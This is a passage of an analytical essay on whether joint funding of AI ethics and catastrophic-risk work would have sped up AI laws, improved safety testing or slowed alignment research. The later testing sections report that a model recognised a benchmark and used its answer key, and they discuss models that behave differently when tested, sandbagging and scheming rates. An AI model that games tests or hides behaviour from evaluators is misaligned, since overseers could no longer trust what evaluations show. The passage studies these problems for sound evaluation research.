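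An earlier effort could have done more. Gebru had co-written a widely read paper on the dangers of large language models before the Commission published its proposal, so the research existed, but nobody with a strong reputation in AI ethics appears to have argued in Brussels in 2021 for covering models from the start. Paying two or three people to do so would have cost very little. This is one of the better cases for joint funding, though a donor would have had to foresee in 2020 that the definition of a product in a European law would matter.

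### What the Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and hacking, even if the model is open. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

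The general duties resemble what ethics researchers wanted. Gebru and colleagues suggested building on model cards and data sheets, the ethics field's standard documents. The extra duties are closer to what the safety side demanded. Uuk describes the risks they address as scaling to a whole society, such as large cyberattacks or chemical and biological threats.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, has more than 125 staff and the advice of 60 independent experts. Companies can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Meta refused, and xAI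 signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only two months, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them against a large company. The rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they probably offer less protection against a system that goes wrong inside a laboratory.

Meanwhile, the EU has postponed much of the original Act. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes changes in May 2026 that significantly delayed some duties, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk uses as December 2027 and August 2028. Europe's ethics-based rules opened the way for its rules on advanced models, but companies will have had to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities more than two years before they must meet the Act's full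 standards for hiring software.

### New York City's audits

According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City's Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial software. A council member proposed it in early 2020, the city enacted it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. Employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tools (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

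The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. American employment regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

*Null Compliance* describes a study in which 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 to see whether employers complied. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ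 in shops or warehouses.

The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. New York City's law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A company with no audit on its website might use no such tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also have paid for an audit and then hidden the result. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), the city's first proposed rules would have covered most such tools, but the final rules were narrower.

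Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and declined to post it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 a day.

Enforcement hardly changed this. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found about 25 companies with published audits and no enforcement action more than a year after the law took effect. Some employers had stopped using the tools, which may have protected applicants or just sent them back to biased human recruiters. In December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. *Local Law 144 statistics*, from AI Audits USA,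 a company in the audit business, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies and the comptroller's staff at least 17.

This law is the best example of a law that ethics research made possible, since auditors took their methods from years of work on algorithmic bias. It also shows how little an early law can achieve. It gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, and it let companies decide whether it applied to them. A law on catastrophic risks with the same design would let a laboratory decide for itself that its model was not dangerous.

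### Colorado's repeal

Colorado enacted a much more ambitious law in May 2024. It covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers and users of these "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using them would also have needed a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments, and would have had to report discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of finding it.

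None of this took effect. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* reports that industry and even the state's governor, Jared Polis, soon complained that the law went too far. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit, claiming that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

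The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must tell people when software will influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a person who can overrule the software. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation. Even this version has no firm enforcement date. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the attorney general has agreed not to enforce it until a court rules on a motion from xAI. xAI doesn't have to file that motion until the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

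Neither version would have done much about catastrophic risks. According to Mondaq, the replacement expressly excludes chat tools that answer questions, unless a company uses them to make an important decision about someone. So it would not cover a chatbot that explained how to make a pathogen.

The backlash may also have reached beyond Colorado. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he cited Colorado's law as his example of an excessive one. The task force could also challenge state laws on catastrophic risks. The equal protection claim against Colorado would be hard to use against those laws, because it depends on how Colorado's law treated discrimination, but the federal government has other grounds for suing a state.

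A donor who helped pass Colorado's law might therefore have made the work of California's safety legislators harder. But the industry disliked state AI laws of every kind, and an administration that shared its view would have found another example to cite.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the closest the American government came to a joint agenda. Wang notes that it covered civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity, and the training of AI models by foreign actors. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination by landlords and in the justice system.

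An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a well-prepared coalition could have sped it up more easily than a law. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year before the order, so officials already had text on discrimination, but they had much less on catastrophic risks.

The order was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and hindered innovation. The first objection suggests that the civil rights provisions made the order a better target, but Trump might have revoked a safety order too because of the second. The institute set up under the order to test advanced models survived with a new name and a narrower mission. The safety work thus lasted a little better than the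 rest, but companies no longer had to report to the government.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main American laws on catastrophic risks came from the states. Encode and its partners sponsored California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In New York, the legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after insisting on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the same developers.

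Few of the tools in California's law came from earlier ethics laws. New York City's law relies on bias audits and notices to job applicants, and Colorado's relied on a duty to prevent discrimination. California's law has nothing similar. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in Biden's order, and the safety plans it requires companies to publish resemble documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been writing voluntarily since 2023. Its protection for whistleblowers is a tool much older than either field.

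Ethics research did contribute in another way, through the model card, which ethics researchers proposed in 2019. The reports that companies already publish on their models descend from it, and SB 53 requires developers to publish such a report when they release a new frontier model. Legislators took the idea from the companies, not from a bias law. Google employed several of its inventors, so catastrophic-risk donors didn't need to pay for the model card.

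New York City's experience also illustrates an advantage of the computing thresholds in frontier AI laws, though the drafters may not have had the city in mind. A computing threshold is crude, but a company can't avoid it by describing its hiring process differently.

### How many months sooner?

The estimates below are judgments. They assume that donors used new money to begin funding ethics research and related policy work by about 2017. The third column gives a plausible range of gains, and the fourth gives a single best guess.

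| Law | What happened | Range of gain | Best guess | Covers the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's audit law | Enacted late 2021, in force July 2023 | 0–12 months | 6 months | No |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Enacted May 2024, never in force | 0–12 months | 3 months | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023, in force August 2025 | 0–6 months | 1 month | Yes |
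| US executive order | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 0–4 months | 1 month | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | SB 53 signed September 2025, RAISE Act December 2025 | 0–12 months | 1–2 months | Yes |

New York City has the highest estimate because its law depended most on work that ethics researchers do. A few more trained auditors and a tested method might have prevented one of the law's two delays. Colorado's legislators needed support from business more than a method, and grants to researchers wouldn't have won that support.

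The EU figure is low because general-purpose models were only one part of a large law. According to Agence Europe, negotiators settled that subject within the first 22 hours of their final talks, then continued negotiating other matters. An earlier agreement on models would not have resolved those disputes. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 32 months after the deal, and phase-in periods written into the law took up most of that time.

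Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, so joint funding could have brought a Californian law forward by 12 months if it had prevented the veto. If the chance of that was 10 to 15 per cent, the expected gain is 1.2 to 1.8 months, which is the range for California. An earlier law there might then have sped up those in New York and Illinois, since states copy each other's bills.

ChatGPT's effect limits all the estimates for the most capable models. Uuk is right that the EU had noticed the problem before November 2022, but the strictest duties appeared only afterwards. In the United States, nearly every serious attempt to regulate these models came after that date. Better preparation could have shortened the time between public alarm and a law, but it couldn't have caused the alarm.

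Passing a law slightly earlier also reduces risk very little unless the danger in those months is high. Let *h* be the yearly chance of catastrophe without the law, and *c* the fraction by which the law reduces it. Bringing the law forward by *m* months then lowers the total risk by about *h* × *c* × *m*/12. With invented values of 0.5 per cent a year for *h*, a tenth for *c* and three months for *m*, the reduction is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. The true reduction is probably smaller because models were less capable in the months that would have been gained, although regulators would have had more time to hire and learn.

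Improving the law could matter more than passing it sooner. With the same yearly risk, a law that reduced it by 12 per cent instead of 10 per cent for ten years would cut total risk by a further 0.1 percentage points, eight times as much as passing the law three months earlier. So any sizeable effect of joint funding through regulation would have come from changes to the law's text. Ethics researchers could have improved the text in some places and added unrelated demands in others. Outside audits are probably the best candidate for improvement. SB 1047 would have required them, but SB 53 does not. People who had watched employers in New York City choose which audits to publish would have known what a stronger clause needed.

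## Would AI systems have been tested better?

A law that requires outside audits protects people only if the auditors have tests that can find the danger. By 2021, ethics researchers had audited commercial AI products, designed standard documents for describing them, and explained how a test can measure the wrong thing precisely. Most tests for catastrophic abilities came later. Joint funding might have helped researchers apply the older methods to these tests sooner.

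### What ethics researchers had built by 2021

In the 2010s several companies sold programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and the usual tests could make these programs look more accurate than they were. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2 per cent of another. They built a more balanced set and tested three commercial programs on it. The programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, the companies were Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and the error rates were 12 per cent for darker-skinned men and 7 per cent for lighter-skinned women.

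An average error rate can hide a gap that large. If a program misclassifies 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, its overall error rate on a test of 95 such men and five such women is only 2.7 per cent.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported the findings and named the companies. All three then released new versions, IBM within 66 days. A second audit in August 2018 found that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent on darker-skinned women. Public naming seems to have worked, but nobody had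 measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they may have improved too.

The audits also showed that measured error rates depend heavily on the scoring. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident. The outside auditors measured 16.97 per cent. Fixing one task also didn't fix related ones. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

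Ethics researchers had also designed the model card. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes it as a way to put expert knowledge into a form that people without deep technical expertise can use. The companies adopted model cards more readily than the openness behind them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an index that gave leading developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. None of them adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had already seen the answers.

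All of this work appeared without money from catastrophic-risk donors. Joint funding could have paid for more of it or brought it into safety testing sooner, but the basic methods didn't depend on that funding.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to software that scores people. One of its cases is COMPAS, whose scores for American defendants Angwin's team had investigated. COMPAS is supposed to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, but its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

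Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit another crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the northern district and a quarter of those in the southern one, so they record 150 arrests in the north and 75 in the south. A program that predicts arrest rates perfectly will rate people in the north as twice as risky, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend. Checking the program against more arrest records will only confirm its scores. To find the fault, someone has to compare the scores with different evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, or ask how well arrests measure crime.

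Safety researchers run into the same problem when they measure safety by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model could score 100 per cent by refusing every blunt request for help with a pathogen, yet still answer ten innocent-looking questions whose answers together provide the same help.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) set out smaller questions that a test designer can ask, such as whether the test covers every important part of the property being measured and whether the score predicts what happens in real use. For a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the designer would ask whether the questions cover practical laboratory skills as well as facts, and whether novices who use a high-scoring model get further in a laboratory than novices who don't. Answering the second question requires an experiment with people, which costs far more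 than a quiz.

### Safety tests in 2026

Many tests still fall short of these standards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68 per cent) rely on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Such tests can't catch a user who assembles a weapon design over a long conversation, or an AI agent that goes wrong on the twentieth step of a task. In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main result is the share of answers that pass or fail, which can give an insult the same weight as a recipe for nerve gas. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principle. Most (81 per cent) cover only harms that their designers specified in advance.

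Yu and colleagues count tests of bias and offensive language as safety benchmarks, so their figures describe both fields. Ethics researchers explained early on what makes a good measurement, but many bias tests just sort answers into biased and unbiased. A donor who had funded AI ethics research in general would have paid for some of those tests too.

To relate test scores to real use, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In their example, a small Anthropic model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful content. Self-harm made up about five in every 10,000 real requests and hateful content about 14. The model would therefore give an unsafe answer about self-harm roughly once in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and a hateful one roughly once in 15,000.

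This works well for common harms but could mislead people about rare ones. If one request in ten million is for serious help with a pathogen (an invented figure) and the model refuses 99 per cent of these, it complies once in a billion requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day would then give such help once a day, even though the rate looks negligible beside the rate for hateful content. The calculation also has to include the number of possible deaths.

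Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, as benchmarks of "harmlessness" often do. The review covers language models in general, and only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks concern alignment, so tests of catastrophic risks could be better or worse than the average. These judgements are also difficult to make, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

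Missing statistics matter a lot when one failure could be a disaster. If a tester tries 100 times to get a forbidden answer and never succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. If a report lists "no failures" but omits the number of attempts, readers cannot tell these two results apart.

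Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, have their own faults. Caban cites an analysis in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in an airline-booking test. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that he surveyed, 26 did not report how much graders agreed beyond chance. He picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share may be lower in the whole field. Another study he cites compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Companies and governments may have private tests for these abilities, but outside researchers can't check whether those tests are any good.

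The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, concludes that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Vishwarupe et al.), partly because models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The report also describes outside assessments as "limited and non-standardised", although twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

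### Which faults could earlier exchange have fixed?

Ethics research was most likely to have helped with unclear concepts, because Jacobs and Wallach had taught how to define what a test should measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier research that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become more capable in general. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. A test designer might have caught this by asking, as Jacobs and Wallach taught, whether the score measured only safety.

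Some evidence suggests that the fields missed chances to learn from each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that researchers typically study benchmark validity and alignment failures separately, though both concern measures that diverge from what people want. Yu and colleagues found that only five of 210 safety benchmarks test for problems other fields had already documented, such as harms that fall unequally on vulnerable groups.

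The exchange began anyway, a few years late. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposed testing AI systems at three levels. For misinformation, testers would ask whether the system produces false statements, whether its users believe them, and whether public trust in shared sources of information suffers. The pathogen case also calls for testing at the user level, because the danger lies in what a person can do with the model's help. The team worked at Google DeepMind and thanked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a critic of Open Philanthropy's network, for his feedback, so he was apparently willing to help a company's researchers with safety testing.

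Jacobs and Wallach's framework has spread too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to the practice of having language models grade other models. Eriksson and colleagues collected roughly 100 critiques of benchmarks from the decade to 2024, and more than half date from 2023 or later. If a donor had paid people like Jacobs and Wallach to work with safety researchers from 2019, safety researchers might have taken up the ideas three or four years sooner. For much of that time, few tests of catastrophic abilities would have existed to improve. But the first generation of tests might have been better, and that matters because designers copy one another. According to Bean and colleagues, 42.6 per cent of benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones.

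The lack of uncertainty estimates has less to do with ethics research. Any competent statistician can add them, and researchers probably leave them out usually because a high score gets a paper more attention than an honest range. A donor could have addressed this at almost no cost, without a new programme, by refusing to fund any test that reported results without uncertainty.

The evidence on outside access is mixed. The face programs were relatively easy to audit because any developer could use them over the internet. An outside auditor of a leading AI model may need a version without its safety filters, records of its training and the company's own test results. Practice has since advanced. When Claude Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute and another outside group evaluated the model.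 Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but they still complain that key parts of the risk assessment are redacted and that outsiders can't reproduce the safety claims.

Ethics researchers could have helped with procedure. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies private notice and a deadline, then published, which is a sensible way to handle a dangerous finding about a model. They could publish everything, but a tester who finds that a model gives good advice on pathogens can't publish the advice, so somebody has to be trusted with the evidence. Companies also decide whether to let outside auditors in, however skilled they are, unless a law requires it.

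### Models that recognise a test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized a web research test as a test. The questions were extremely specific and combined many conditions, so they looked like benchmark questions rather than anything a user would ask. The model guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. This did not require the answers to have leaked into its training data, so the usual checks for leaks would have missed the problem.

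*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases in which models appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal states into words, and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark. The share was 16 per cent in a test of destructive coding and under 1 per cent in real conversations. Models often don't state these suspicions. In one evaluation, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned being tested in only about 9 per cent of transcripts.

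The strongest evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models recognised that they were being tested.

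Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. If a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, it schemes in 25 per cent of real cases. A regulator who tolerates up to 10 per cent would approve it based on the tests. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, since an average can't reveal the differential. On an equal mixture of tests and real use, a model that always behaves well in tests and always badly in real use has the same 50 per cent average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

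Two of these researchers work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and they build on Jacobs and Wallach. Ethics research has therefore contributed even to this problem, though mainly by encouraging caution about conclusions. The researchers' audit procedure replaces the claim that a model rarely deceives with a narrower one about the conditions under which testers saw it behave honestly. They say the procedure doesn't stop a model from adapting to tests. It could keep a regulator from relying on a worthless score, but the regulator would still not know whether the model was dangerous.

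To see how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, someone has to disguise tests as ordinary use or read the model's internal states, as Anthropic did. Both are jobs for technical researchers. Some tests can't be disguised, because the task never comes up in ordinary use. The problem also arises only in capable models. No system available in 2017 could have identified the benchmark it was being tested on and searched for the answers, so a donor then could have funded only theoretical work on the problem.

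Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or a little more training. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that people can program a model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator therefore has to test what a determined expert could get the model to do. The auditors of face programs instead used each program as an ordinary customer would, because they wanted to know how it treated people in ordinary use. Most auditors of hiring or lending software have never needed to draw out hidden abilities.

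### One body for both fields

Governments came closest to trying out a combination of the two fields. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's planned to evaluate harms to society, including biased outputs, as well as abilities useful for weapons and the risk of losing control of AI. The American institute was part of NIST, the agency that had measured racial differences in the accuracy of facial recognition four years earlier.

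The British and American AI safety institutes both narrowed their focus in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

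Bias was thus part of the British institute's stated work for only about 15 months, too short a time to show whether studying both kinds of harm in one place improves the tests for either. Some work connecting the two continued after the institute was renamed. In 2026 it published work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which found a gap of 24 percentage points on its sycophancy scale between messages phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. Bean and colleagues' review also has at least one author affiliated with the institute. The institute evidently does careful measurement even without a mandate to study bias.

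The episode suggests that an official body's joint remit is fragile, because a new government, or the same one with new priorities, can drop the part it dislikes. Private donors could have kept the bias work going after the governments dropped it. That would have helped people harmed by biased systems but done little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, since both governments kept the testing that bears on weapons.

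### Would anyone have acted on better results?

A better test lowers the risk only if someone changes a decision because of it. The audits of face programs led to changes in products that were already on sale. A larger change came in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. That was two years after the first audit and followed mass protests over racial equality, so the findings probably needed political pressure to have this effect.

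Safety tests have also changed how companies release models. Coefficient Giving notes that GPT-5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI released it in August 2025 with extra safeguards. The same year, OpenAI reported that it had made repairs to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, after the British and American institutes found weaknesses in it. Companies do sometimes act on test results, but it is much harder to show that they acted because a test was better than the one before it. GPT-5 may have crossed the threshold simply because it was more capable, and a cruder test might have shown the same thing.

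The donors also funded better tests directly. Coefficient Giving paid for Percy Liang of Stanford to create Cybench, which tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, which tests skills useful in biological research. Evaluators use both on leading models before release. Liang had already led a project that scored language models on bias and toxic language as well as accuracy, so this grant connected the two fields without any programme for AI ethics. Coefficient Giving says that evaluators use the tests, but it doesn't point to a release that either test stopped or delayed.

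It does cite a survey that connects a test score to catastrophe. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Within months, leading models had reached some of those abilities. Checking construct validity means looking for this kind of link between a score and the harm it stands for. But the link rests on forecasts, which nobody can check against a record of past epidemics caused with AI.

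An invented example shows how the gains from different improvements compare. Suppose that 100 new models are dangerous, and that half of them hide the danger during tests. Suppose also that today's tests catch 60 per cent of the models that don't hide it and none of those that do, and that companies act on 70 per cent of the warnings. Companies would then stop 21 dangerous models. Any one of these changes would increase that number: catching 80 per cent of the models that don't hide the danger would stop seven more, acting on 90 per cent of warnings would stop six more, and catching a fifth of the models that hide the danger would stop seven more.

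Joint funding would mostly have improved tests for models that don't hide how dangerous they are. It would have brought only part of that improvement, and only for the few years before safety researchers adopted the same methods. Better laws and firmer company rules would make companies act on warnings. Detecting models that hide their danger depends on technical alignment research, so a donor who paid for better tests by cutting that research could easily have reduced the number of dangerous models caught.

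## Would technical alignment research have slowed?

Funding AI ethics research could have made catastrophe more likely if it had slowed technical alignment research, even if it had also produced better tests and laws. This dilution objection is the main reason to think that catastrophic-risk donors were right to specialise. Its strength depends on how much research their money bought, which changed a great deal between 2015 and 2026.

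### The objection at full strength

When Open Philanthropy took up the problem, hardly anyone was working on it. Its 2015 review mentioned only Musk's $10 million and a few fairly small non-profit and academic institutes. In 2016, Karnofsky cited this neglect as a reason for choosing the cause, along with its importance and a reasonable chance of progress. Hoffman, Omidyar and several foundations were soon funding AI ethics research. If Open Philanthropy had given $5 million less to alignment in 2017, probably nobody would have made up the difference, whereas an ethics project it turned down could have applied to another funder.

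The damage might also have grown with time, because researchers train their successors. If a field of 100 researchers grew by 30 per cent a year (both figures are invented), it would have 816 after eight years. If lost grants had left it with 90 researchers at the start, it would have 734, so the shortfall would have grown from ten people to 82. The field would still be only 10 per cent smaller, or about five months behind at that growth rate. Five months would matter if a company was about to build a dangerous system and the method for controlling it wasn't ready.

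Coefficient Giving says the benefits of early work compound especially strongly in AI safety. But the field also grew for reasons that had little to do with early grants. Coefficient Giving says that progress in AI greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. A programmer who took up the subject after using ChatGPT would probably have done so even if the field had been a tenth smaller in 2017, though she might have waited longer for a mentor.

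A joint programme might also have changed who worked on alignment. Grantmakers choose reviewers, reviewers choose which applicants to fund, and some of those applicants become reviewers a few years later. If half the reviewers had cared mainly about bias, they might have favoured alignment projects that helped current users over research on systems nobody had built yet.

Separate calls for proposals would have reduced this danger. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and marked others as facing a high bar, so applicants with different interests would have found it hard to use the money for other work. Open Philanthropy also wrote that many researchers had recently switched into safety and done useful work there. But these researchers had agreed to change their subject, which ethics researchers with their own grants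 would have had no reason to do.

### How much research a dollar buys

When a donor cuts funding by a tenth, research usually falls by less than a tenth. The donor drops the weakest projects first, a laboratory that loses a grant may delay buying computers before it dismisses its best researcher, and a professor can carry on with a smaller team. Elasticity measures the percentage change in research for each 1% change in funding. At an elasticity of 1, research falls in proportion to the cut. An elasticity near 0 means that a cut does little harm, because something other than money is scarce.

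If research output is proportional to funding raised to the power *e*, where *e* is the elasticity, a cut of a fraction *c* leaves (1 − *c*)<sup>*e*</sup> of the original output. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 per cent cut leaves 0.8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 0.89 of the research, a loss of 11 per cent. The table shows the loss for cuts of three sizes.

| Cut in funding | Loss at *e* = 0.2 | Loss at *e* = 0.5 | Loss at *e* = 1 |
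|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 13% | 29% | 50% |

These losses apply to the whole field only if one donor pays for all of it. If the donor supplies half the money, a 20 per cent cut in its grants is a 10 per cent cut for the field, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the loss falls to about 5 per cent. If other funders replace half of the missing grants, the loss falls to about 2.5 per cent.

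Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research responds to changes in funding. The best available evidence is what funders and research leaders said was scarce at the time, but they often had an interest in the answer. Organisations tend to report a shortage of whatever they are seeking, whether staff or money.

### 2015 to 2021: too few people and too few ideas

Money does not seem to have been the main limit in the early years. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that his organisation was making a bigger bet on AI than on its other causes, though "not necessarily in terms of funding". Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that a lack of talent and of "strategic clarity" had held it back at first, meaning that nobody was sure which research would help. Researchers could write theory about a machine that tampers with its reward, or watch a simple program exploit a flaw in a game, but they had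 no system resembling the kind they feared.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours heard similar things from the leaders of effective altruism organisations it surveyed for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In April 2019 it added a warning that its talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that naming the specific skills a problem lacked was more useful than calling a field short of talent. In its *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd gave the example of AI safety research, where he said DeepMind, OpenAI and even non-profits had plenty of money but the field lacked particular kinds of people.

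Money can help to produce such people, as the first $250,000 for MATS did, but this kind of grant was small. A fifth of the donor's AI money in an average year before 2023 was about $8 million, or about 32 times that first grant. A donor who moved that much to ethics but valued training could have cut almost anything else instead. It is harder to say whether staff would still have had time to notice a student side project. Karnofsky's senior colleagues were already short of time, so the objection applies more strongly to their attention than to the budget.

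A reasonable guess for the elasticity in this period is 0.1 to 0.3. A 20 per cent cut in technical grants would then have reduced the research by 2 to 6 per cent. At the 30 per cent growth rate used above, the field would have been one to three months behind. The loss could have been much larger or smaller by chance, since a few people produced a large part of the early work and the field might have lost one of them because of a cut.

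### What did the research achieve, and who else would have done it?

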